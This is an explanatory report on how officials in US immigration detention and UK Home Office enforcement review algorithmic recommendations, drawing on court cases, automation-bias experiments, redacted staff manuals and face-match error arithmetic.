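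The answer matters because the remedies differ greatly. Training, published error rates and a rule that officers decide before seeing the software's recommendation might help someone who trusts it too much. They would not help Reyes, who needs either protection from blame when she releases someone or a decision-maker outside her chain of command. Hausman suggests that agencies announce policy changes made through software as openly as any other policy change. This would give outsiders a policy to challenge, though it would not make officers more independent.

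### The New York lawsuit

In New York, outsiders did challenge it. In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, filed a class action called *Velesaca v. Decker*. They argued that ICE's New York office had a secret "No-Release Policy", although the law entitled many of the people it arrested to an individual decision. As Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* recounts, the complaint said that ICE had released 47 percent of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3 percent afterwards. (The 47 percent includes people who were offered bond and the 3 percent does not. On the same basis, the later figure is about 4 percent.)

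The government mainly argued that the policy did not exist and that officers were using their discretion in each case. It conceded that such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least without a formal rulemaking. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found the detention statistics persuasive. On March 31, 2020, he ordered the office to return to individual assessments.

In a 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to train its officers, record the reasons for each initial decision on a worksheet, share quarterly reports and not adopt a blanket no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The settlement did not require a particular outcome in any case.

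Detention outcomes barely changed. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody, a detention rate of 99.8 percent, according to the plaintiffs' figures in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect in New York*. Most of that period fell under the Biden administration, so the practice did not depend on who was president. The plaintiffs returned to court in March 2025. Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, and Newsday quotes him as writing that the statistics indicated no real change in the office's policies or practices. He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that he extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

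The settlement is a rough test of the two explanations. Worksheets and training are sensible remedies for officers who aren't thinking hard enough about each case, but New York's officers had both and kept detaining nearly everyone.

### What officers could still decide after 2025

The RCA's assessments of danger and flight risk matter only if the law lets ICE choose whether to detain someone. One provision of immigration law allows release on bond or other conditions if the person is neither a danger nor a flight risk. Under another, ICE "shall" detain certain people who are "seeking admission". Earlier administrations, including Trump's first, applied the second provision mainly to people who had recently crossed the border.

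On July 8, 2025, ICE's acting director told staff in a memo that mandatory detention covered anyone who had entered without inspection, however long ago. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* quotes the memo. Officers could release these people only through parole, a separate and narrower power, and immigration judges could no longer give them bond hearings. On September 5 the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that hears appeals from immigration judges, adopted the same reading in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. It held that the judges could not grant bond to people who were in the country without having been admitted.

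This removed both the officer's choice and the main check on it, which was a detained person's ability to ask an immigration judge to review the case afresh. That review had made a wrong score matter less. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described people who had lived in the United States for years, many with citizen children, whom ICE detained "without a determination of their flight risk and dangerousness". The RCA's accuracy and officers' understanding of it make no difference to people detained this way.

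By January 2026, more than 300 federal judges had ruled against the policy in over 1,600 cases, according to Politico reporting summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Most of these rulings helped only the person who sued. A California court declared the policy unlawful for a nationwide class, but American Immigration Council's *Trump's Radical Mandatory Immigration Detention Policy Upheld by US Appeals Court* reports that the government refused to follow that judgment and argued that *Yajure Hurtado* overrode it. A 2022 Supreme Court decision bars lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions on immigration detention, so judges had no easy way to make the government comply.

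Nine appeals courts have ruled against the government's reading, while the Fifth and Eighth Circuits have accepted it. On October 1, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to settle the question, as reported in Roll Call's *Trump’s immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026). The case concerns Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who entered in 2005, applied for asylum in 2016 and had a work permit when ICE detained him without bond in 2025. A judge ordered a bond hearing and later found him eligible for release. A ruling against the government would restore officers' discretion, but the New York figures show that officers who have discretion don't necessarily use it.

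Until then, officers keep the most discretion over people who entered legally, for example on a visa that has since expired, unless another law requires their detention. Officers can also still grant parole.

Discretion over monitoring has also narrowed. In June 2025, ICE told its staff to put people in its monitoring program on ankle monitors "whenever possible". *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026) cites ICE figures showing that 53,192 people wore one on July 11, 2026, up from 20,012 at the earliest count of Trump's second term. In late July, DHS summoned hundreds of Haitians in Ohio who had held temporary protection from deportation, and many left wearing a monitor. The month before, two legal organisations had filed a class action against an internal ICE memo on using the devices.

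If the program is still about as large as it was in late 2024, roughly three-quarters of the people in it do not wear an ankle monitor, so officers are either making exceptions or waiting for equipment. But an officer told to use monitors "whenever possible" has to consider whether one is available and practical, not how likely the person is to abscond, which the Hurricane Score was supposed to estimate on a scale of 1 to 5. An officer who followed that instruction would have had little use for the score, though that may not be why DHS retired it about a year after the order.

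## What experiments show about people who review machine advice

ICE's records show what officers decided after they saw the software's recommendation, but not what the same officers would have decided without it. Experiments can measure how machine advice changes people's decisions. A researcher gives the advice to some people and withholds it from others, or gives people wrong advice and counts how many follow it. Psychologists began running such experiments in the 1990s with simulated cockpits, and researchers have since tested military cadets, recruiters, bank staff and civil servants. The studies of judges use real cases.

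### Omission and commission

People who work with an automated aid typically make two kinds of error. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, an ICE officer might overlook a man's serious illness because the software raised no warning. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid though it is wrong, either without checking other evidence or despite evidence against it. The officer would make this error if she detained the man because the software rated him a high flight risk, when his file shows that he has attended every hearing.

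The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors in an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Skitka explains in *Automation* that 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also pressing the right button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all.

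Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, among those the aid did not announce (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
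| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | none given |
| All events handled correctly (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right and helped them with the ordinary events.

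Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. The aided students handled 94.4 percent of events correctly when the aid was right and 47 percent when it was wrong. Without the aid, students handled 83.7 percent correctly. If e is the share of events on which the aid is wrong, the two groups do equally well when

0.944 × (1 − e) + 0.470 × e = 0.837

which gives an e of about 0.23. In the experiment the aid was wrong 12 percent of the time. An aid that was wrong more than 23 percent of the time would have been worse than none, assuming that students went on trusting it as much. Nobody outside ICE can do this calculation for the RCA, because ICE has not published how often its recommendations are wrong.

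On average, the students underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, and they were just as pessimistic about its instructions. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. That feeling may have contributed to the errors, but the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

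### Workload, reliability and training

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, use limits on attention to explain why people would follow an aid they believe is wrong almost one time in five. People monitor an automated task less closely when they have to do other tasks by hand at the same time, as the students did with the joystick. An aid's good record makes this worse, because each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer. When the aid does fail, the person is looking elsewhere. Noticing a failure can make people more careful again.

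In detention decisions, officers would rarely notice such a failure, because it is hard to tell afterwards that a detention was needless. Recommendations to detain will therefore seldom look wrong, and officers who learn from experience will check them less.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Experience may still help a little. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions.

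A second experiment by Skitka suggests that one kind of training can reduce the problem. It used 144 students, and half of the crews had one person while the other half had two. The experimenters told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

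Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had heard only that they could verify, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid missed. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second crew member each made no significant difference to either kind of error.

These results are discouraging for agencies that rely on a second reviewer or an instruction to validate the output. But the second student did not represent second reviewers well, having watched the same screen while working through a stack of multiplication problems. Someone who decides the case separately, without seeing the first person's answer, might do better. An ICE supervisor falls between these two cases, deciding later but seeing the recommendation from the start.

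### Rejecting good advice

Some recent experiments find that people reject advice more readily than they follow it blindly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid in 9 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

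The 9 percent and Skitka's 65 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that automation bias has nearly vanished. Skitka's figure covers only cases in which the aid was wrong, whereas some of the advice in the newer experiment was right. The newer experiment also measured only errors of commission, and people who are suspicious of an AI's advice could still fail to notice what it leaves out. Cadets differ from the public in age and education, and the army selected them, so their lower figure is weak evidence that military training protects people from automation bias.

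### Officials and selective adherence

Someone who follows bad advice from a computer might have followed the same advice from a colleague. *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes an experiment that tested this by asking people in the Netherlands to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

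Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice, so their results are compatible. Someone who defers too much to both sources would count as unbiased in the Dutch experiment but would still be a bad reviewer.

The next experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

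A further experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody had run the same experiment on civil servants before the scandal.

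*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. This tendency can be a safeguard when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but it also means that good advice has little effect on an officer who is mistaken.

### Do reviewers correct a discriminatory AI?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a larger experiment to test whether people would correct discriminatory advice. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the team used the results to train models to predict who would do well. The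 models were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees and are far more basic than today's leading AI systems. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The "fair" models left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. A third received advice from a generic model, a third from a fair one, and a third received none. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, including that being a woman had lowered it.

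The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without any AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

But neither AI strongly influenced the professionals. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they rejected so much good advice that they earned no more with an AI than without one. They still followed biased advice often enough to discriminate against women.

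Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. Their regressions support this only in part. Professionals' stated preferences for men or for Germans affected their choices about as much without an AI as with one. The AI's bias seems to have added to the professionals' own biases without making those biases more influential.

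EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), as presented by the Commission, concluded that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination". That is a fair conclusion about the oversight in the experiment, but that oversight was limited. The professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI did, so they had no independent information to correct it with. They were also paid more for picking strong performers, whether or not they chose fairly. An immigration officer who has interviewed someone may know things that the software doesn't.

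The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer's views and did not want to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, but Reyes, the invented ICE officer, would probably have said the same.

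### Judges and risk scores

Judges have much more independence than recruiters and often use it to depart from risk scores. American states adopted these scores partly to send fewer people to jail. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warned that the scores' effects "depend crucially on how judges use them".

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Judging Risk*, a study of how the state's judges use it. The assessment was meant to identify low-risk drug and property offenders who could avoid prison, but the scores are only advisory. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk assessment but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in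 incarceration.

The working paper version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. However, judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

This leniency isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. Age is a good predictor of reoffending, so an accurate tool will rate many young people as high risk. A judge can accept that prediction and still think a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. Stevenson and Doleac think the departures suggest judges had other objectives. If so, reoffending rates alone can't show whether the judges were wrong.

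Kentucky adopted a pretrial tool as a bail reform, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges there ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in release grew without an increase in total releases. In Virginia, the institute adds, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. It also notes that human discretion has sometimes corrected an algorithm's bias, so the Kentucky results don't show that judges should always follow the score.

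### Why frequent overrides prove little

The judges in these studies clearly did not just accept the software's recommendations, but whether they oversaw it well depends on which ones they rejected. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that many judges who overrode an algorithm predicted worse than the algorithm did.

Where there are only two options, such as detain and release, the effect of overrides on accuracy is easy to work out. Each correct override turns a wrong decision into a right one, and each mistaken override does the opposite. If q is the share of overrides that are correct, then

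change in right decisions = number of overrides × (2q − 1)

so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right. The first officer overrides 200 at random. About 40 of these overrides will be correct, and the number of right decisions will fall from 800 to about 680. The second officer overrides 50, each after finding something in the file that the software missed. Of these overrides, 40 are correct, and the number of right decisions rises to 830. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would wrongly conclude that the first officer was four times as vigilant as the second.

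This calculation treats needless detention and mistaken release as equally bad. Suppose instead that a needless detention is three times as bad as releasing someone who then absconds. An officer who overrides a recommendation to detain then does more good than harm if she is right more than a quarter of the time, while one who overrides a recommendation to release has to be right more than three-quarters of the time.

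Hausman found that before June 2017, ICE officers overrode most recommendations to release. It is unknown whether the officers were right often enough, because the people they detained had no chance to abscond.

### What applies to immigration officers

Errors of omission probably carry over best to immigration enforcement, because they require only that someone relies on software to direct their attention. The students in Skitka's experiment could see every gauge but still missed 41 percent of the events that the aid did not announce. A border agent who waits for alerts from surveillance towers may not be watching the rest of the ground at all. The 41 percent figure comes from a joystick task, and there is no reason to expect the same rate at a border.

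Errors of commission depend more on the setting. The students were earning course credit, had about ten seconds to respond to each gauge, and knew that nobody would be hurt if they were wrong. An officer with an afternoon to decide and a detainee in front of her could be much more careful. But the students could detect a wrong instruction by checking a gauge that was always right, and the officer has nothing similar to tell her whether someone will abscond.

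ICE's own records are more useful than any of the experiments for understanding selective adherence. The experiments mainly show that the habit is not unique to ICE. The result from the Dutch civil servants is the most hopeful, because it suggests that officials may drop the habit, at least for a while, when they are thinking about discrimination.

Less of this research applies directly to advice from language models. Skitka's aid gave short instructions, and the Joint Research Centre's models gave grades made of plus and minus signs. A language model can write a page on why a particular man should stay in detention. An officer could find mistakes in that page more easily than in a score, because she could check each stated fact against the file. But she might also find it so convincing that she never opens the file. These experiments can't settle which is more likely.

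Immigration agencies should be most cautious about assuming that their officers would override machine advice as readily as the judges did. A judge hears from both sides and does not work for the prosecutor. An ICE officer works for the agency seeking to remove the person, usually decides before the person has found a lawyer, and may have to justify a release to a supervisor. In that respect, the officer is more like the recruiters who put their employer first.

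## How the UK Home Office's review screens treat accepting and rejecting

ICE officers had to write a justification only when they overrode the software. The UK Home Office has a similar rule in IPIC, its tool for recommending people for enforcement action. But ICE's tool could recommend release, at least until 2017, while IPIC recommends only enforcement steps. IPIC's users therefore have to explain their decision only when they take no action against someone.

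The details come from heavily redacted staff manuals that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. The manuals are the main evidence in Privacy International's August 2025 complaint to the ICO, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office*. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office used to review GPS tags.

### One case in IPIC

The Home Office piloted IPIC in 2016 with three business rules and has since added more. The rules now cover preparing removals, tracing people who abscond, and passing names to other public bodies, which may then charge people for medical care or stop their benefits. Another set covers people who report regularly to the Home Office, and can recommend detaining them when they attend.

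Suppose Marcos, a Brazilian, has overstayed his visa and reports to a Home Office centre once a month. IPIC can draw on 17 kinds of data about him, including his nationality, addresses, travel, past detention, criminal record, health markers, and associates. The rule for preparing removals then includes or excludes him according to conditions that the Home Office has blacked out. It might, for instance, include people who have no right to stay and exclude anyone with an undecided asylum claim.

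Next, a manager decides who will review his case, and when. In IPIC, a "manager" is anyone with the right level of access, whatever their rank. According to the Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), the manager creates a work group, picks one action for it, and filters the recommendations by age, nationality, region or reporting date. The nationality filter can select or exclude particular countries. After the manager allocates the results, IPIC keeps adding people who start to meet the criteria and removing those who no longer do. Managers who don't want their team to consider certain recommendations can put those recommendations in a group with no caseworkers.

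The nationality filter has an obvious practical use. The Home Office's equality assessment mentions finding people for charter flights, and passengers on a flight to Brazil, for example, must be people whom Brazil will admit. But managers can combine the filters, and Privacy International points out that they could select people of one nationality who are due at a particular centre on a particular day. The Home Office previously used nationality to sort people in a visa tool, which it dropped after a legal challenge.

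A caseworker in the group clicks "Get Next" and sees Marcos's case because it has the highest priority of those left. His page has seven tabs: personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The Home Office says caseworkers must also check the casework database Atlas and any other relevant system before they decide.

This is a duty to look beyond the recommendation, but the manuals don't explain which records matter most or how to weigh them. To detain Marcos lawfully, an official has to consider how soon the Home Office could remove him, what risk he poses and how vulnerable he is. Separate Home Office policies cover that assessment, so a well-trained caseworker may still know how to do it.

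A more serious problem is that Atlas is not an independent source. IPIC runs on Home Office records, so if a clerk never entered Marcos's new asylum claim, both systems will probably show no barrier to his removal. Unlike the gauges in Skitka's experiment, the Home Office's records can be wrong. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes errors in a different system, the border watch list. After the Home Office replaced the watch-list platform in October 2024, staff could no longer correct records themselves. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of error reports, which made it almost impossible to identify which record to correct. Border staff wrongly detained people for extra checks because of inaccurate records.

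### Accept, reject or hold

The caseworker now has three buttons. This is what each one requires under the rules for preparing removals:

| | Accept | Reject | Place on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | One or more from a list, with an explanation | One from a list, with an explanation |
| Other records | Confirm that any updates are done | Update where applicable | No instruction |
| How long staff can change the decision in IPIC | 5 days | 20 days | No limit |

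(Privacy International describes the explanation for a rejection as an optional box. The manual lists it as a step.)

Accepting is the only choice that does not require a reason. Rejecting requires one, and so does holding a case. Privacy International found the same difference in all the sets of rules it examined and calls it a "design nudge".

The Home Office collects reasons for rejections to find faults in its rules and data. For example, if many caseworkers reject recommendations because the people have already left the country, someone can fix the rule. But this method finds only the mistakes that caseworkers notice. When a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation, nobody writes anything down, so the people who maintain the rules learn nothing from the mistake.

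The reasons users select may not be very informative. An internal evaluation of IPIC found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the list. Either the list lacked common reasons or users were picking the quickest option.

Under another instruction, in the manual for sharing names with other public bodies, managers who check a sample of accepted and rejected cases should alert the team behind the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting, and the instruction is compatible with that, because a burst of rejections is a good sign of a broken rule. A long run of acceptances can also be a warning, since it might mean that caseworkers have stopped reading the cases, but Privacy International mentions no instruction to report one.

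Privacy International also says the time limits nudge caseworkers toward accepting, but this is less convincing, because having 20 days to undo a rejection could make them more willing to reject. The limits matter more for correcting mistakes. If the caseworker realises on the eighth day that she should not have accepted the recommendation for Marcos, she can no longer change her decision in IPIC, though she may be able to stop the action through other systems. If she had wrongly rejected it, she would have had 12 more days to change her decision. Under the rules for EU citizens who were refused settled status, however, both kinds of decision take effect when the next weekly batch arrives.

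### What ten extra minutes would cost

The effect of unequal paperwork depends on how much time a caseworker has. Suppose she works seven and a half hours, or 450 minutes, and has to review 40 cases a day. Accepting takes ten minutes per case, including the checks, and rejecting takes ten minutes longer. Then

rejections that fit = (minutes in the shift − cases × minutes per acceptance) / extra minutes per rejection

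= (450 − 40 × 10) / 10 = 5

The reviewer has 50 spare minutes and each rejection takes 10 extra minutes, so she can reject five of 40 recommendations, or 12.5 percent. If eight are wrong and she spots them all, rejecting them would take 80 extra minutes. She would have to stay half an hour late, leave three cases for the next day, or accept three recommendations she knows are wrong.

If she reads more carefully, spending one more minute on every case, the checks take 440 minutes and she has time for only one rejection. She will probably find more errors but be able to act on fewer of them.

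These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a rejection took only one extra minute, she could reject all 40 recommendations and still finish on time. When a caseworker accepts a recommendation to move someone to digital reporting, staff still have to set that person up on the system. If the same caseworker does this, accepting could take her longer than rejecting. The Home Office could find out which takes longer by timing both, but the released manuals contain no timings and no daily quota.

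Requiring officials to explain each acceptance at the same length as a rejection would remove the difference between the two, but an official spending 20 minutes on each case would finish only 22 a day. The Home Office is unlikely to agree to this because it adopted IPIC to save staff time. It could instead ask officials to explain a small random sample of acceptances.

### The tool for reviewing GPS tags

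The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) gave caseworkers less discretion than IPIC does. The Home Office used it for people it is legally required to monitor, mainly foreign nationals facing deportation after a criminal conviction. Every three months a caseworker reviews whether the monitoring is still appropriate. From November 2022, the caseworker filled in a form and the tool recommended either "red" (keep the person on an ankle tag) or "green" (move them to the carried device with the fingerprint scanner).

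Part of the form was filled in automatically, including a harm score based on the person's offence. Scores went up to 600 and fell into five tiers, each with minimum periods on the ankle tag and then on the carried device. A score of 400 or more put someone in the second-highest tier, which typically corresponded to a six-year sentence and meant about 12 months on the tag and 30 on the device. The Home Office has not explained how it calculated the score.

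Suppose a caseworker thought that a score of 420 exaggerated the danger posed by a man who had worn an ankle tag for nine months. According to Privacy International's reading of the training materials, she could not change the score. Her only task regarding it was to check that the minimum period had passed before moving him to the carried device. She could accept or reject the tool's recommendation but could not shorten the period.

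Neither recommendation would have ended the monitoring. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether a person still needed to be monitored, but none of the forms the tool generated had wording for removing a device altogether. A person could write to the Home Office and ask for a separate review without the tool, though many would not have known this without a lawyer.

The form made it easier to keep someone on an ankle tag than to move them to a carried device. If none of the listed high risks applied, a caseworker could still keep the tag by choosing "other" from a menu. To move someone because of a vulnerability, the caseworker needed evidence and confirmation that a sufficiently senior official had made the request. An authorising officer also had to approve any move and could send the case back. A decision to keep the tag seems to have led only to feedback, so someone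 left on it unnecessarily had no comparable second check. The Home Office has some reason to be cautious about moving people, because it may lose track of someone who has committed a serious crime.

The tool also supplied text for the caseworker's reasoning. Its standard text for moving someone to the carried device included the words "I have decided it is proportionate". This wording would have been the same however long the caseworker had spent on the case.

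The tool also treated wearers as non-compliant, whatever their harm tier, if their device sent no data for more than seven days "without mitigation". A gap that long is a serious lapse in monitoring, but a broken device can cause it as easily as a person trying to hide. The exception for mitigation would have protected people with faulty devices only if they knew they had to explain the gap. Other limits, on missed appointments and flat batteries, varied by tier. The Home Office has kept these limits secret, so a person could exceed one without knowing it existed.

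The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence of efficiency gains. Privacy International doubts this. It cites a May 2024 letter in which the Home Office told a man's lawyers that staff had entered his details into a "support tool" during a scheduled review. The date of that review is redacted in the public version of the complaint, so the review could have taken place before August 2023. The Home Office's January 2025 bail policy still said decision-makers "may have access" to such a tool, but that text could be outdated.

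### How often caseworkers say no

The manuals show that accepting an IPIC recommendation takes less explanation than rejecting one. Establishing whether this leads caseworkers to accept more recommendations, or to accept bad ones, would require records of actual decisions, very few of which are public.

The IPIC evaluation noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it gives no figure for the increase, and better recommendations could also have raised the rate.

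Caseworkers sometimes reject recommendations. The law firm Duncan Lewis found references to IPIC in its clients' Home Office files. According to Privacy International, these references concerned clear-cut obstacles, such as a missing travel document, and gave no sign that anyone had weighed all the facts. They suggest a shallow review, but they come from one firm's clients, and a caseworker who wrote a short note may still have considered the case carefully.

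The one useful figure on the tagging tool covers May 22 to August 14, 2023, when the Home Office says it was using the tool in every case. It carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews in that period and ended monitoring in 0.9 percent of them, or about 16. The law requires monitoring for this group unless it would be impractical or breach their human rights, so a low rate is to be expected, although Privacy International sees it as proof of defective oversight. The figure also doesn't show how often caseworkers rejected a red or green recommendation. A comparison with the reviews that staff did by hand after August 2023 would be more informative. If staff ended monitoring much more often without the tool, the tool's lack of a third option probably made a difference.

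The Home Office already has the equivalent data for IPIC. Managers can download a spreadsheet of every decision for a chosen period, with the caseworker's ID, the date, any reasons for rejection, and whether anyone later changed the decision. The Home Office could easily use this to calculate how often each caseworker rejects recommendations under each rule. To find out whether the rejections were right, someone would have to review the cases again.

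### The Home Office's answer and the open complaint

The Home Office says a person reviews every IPIC recommendation before any decision that would affect a migrant. It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and the ICO found this "evident" from the manuals in its November 2024 ruling on disclosure. The unredacted text of the manual for preparing removals explains how to reject a recommendation and requires checks first, but it does not encourage staff to reject unsuitable ones.

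The Home Office also stressed that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. Under the removals manual, the caseworker who clicks "Accept" must then confirm that she has recorded any updates in those systems. The extra step therefore seems to give the same person more work without a second person reviewing the decision.

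The Home Office argued that people would game the rules. It also told the ICO that the filters and work groups could reveal which kinds of cases it was about to target. The second argument is stronger, because someone who knew that officers were about to look for Brazilians at a certain centre could stay away. It justifies hiding current filter settings, but not overall rejection rates.

When it upheld the redactions, the ICO accepted that IPIC uses no profiling, although the Home Office's own impact assessment, as Privacy International quotes it, acknowledged profiling that could significantly affect people. But the ruling was about freedom of information. The ICO treated the data protection arguments as largely irrelevant and did not examine the quality of the human review.

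Privacy International's complaint of August 18, 2025 asks the ICO to do that. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. In May 2026, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* still listed no outcome, and the ICO does not appear to have announced one since. Long waits may be common. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) describes critics threatening the ICO with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools that the Home Office is trialling or using.

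Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls for an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office from processing data with either tool, or at least make it comply with data protection law. The ICO acted on an earlier complaint from the group when it found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive GPS tagging was. Privacy International has also requested an assessment notice, which would let the ICO inspect how the Home Office uses the tools and ask for the spreadsheets of accepted and rejected recommendations.

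## Whether an officer can check a face match

A Home Office caseworker who doubts an IPIC recommendation can check it only against other Home Office records. An officer with a face match seems better able to check it, because she can compare the photo with the person in front of her. The usefulness of that comparison depends on how the software found the photo and what other information the officer has.

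### One photo or a hundred million

Face recognition software converts each photo into a list of numbers and calculates how similar any two lists are. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match.

At a passport gate, face recognition software compares the traveller's face with only one photo, the one in the passport. This only tests whether the traveller is the person identified in the passport. An officer who photographs a stranger wants to know who the person is, so the software compares that photo with every photo in a database, called a gallery, and returns the most similar ones.

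The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that still reach the threshold. Every photo in the gallery is another chance for that to happen, so

expected false candidates ≈ gallery size × false match rate

Suppose face-matching software wrongly matches photos of two different people once in 10 million comparisons. A passport gate using it would let through about one in 10 million people who tried a random stranger's passport. Each search of 100 million photos with the same software would return about ten wrong people. If the screen shows only the best candidate, the officer sees one plausible face and doesn't learn that there were others.

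The databases behind ICE's phone app, Mobile Fortify, hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Many people appear in them more than once, and a scan may search only some of the images. With a false match rate of one in 10 million, a scan that searched all of them would return about 120 wrong photos. The rate would have to be about one in 120 billion for only one scan in 100 to return a wrong photo.

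(The formula treats the gallery as a random crowd. Relatives look alike, and so do people of the same age, sex and ancestry, so a gallery with many people who resemble the person stopped will produce more false candidates than the average rate implies.)

### Setting the threshold

An agency can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more true ones, because a bad photo of the right person may no longer be similar enough. These invented figures show the trade for a gallery of 100 million photos:

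| Threshold | False match rate | Expected false candidates per search | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1% |
| Medium | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 3% |
| High | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 10% |

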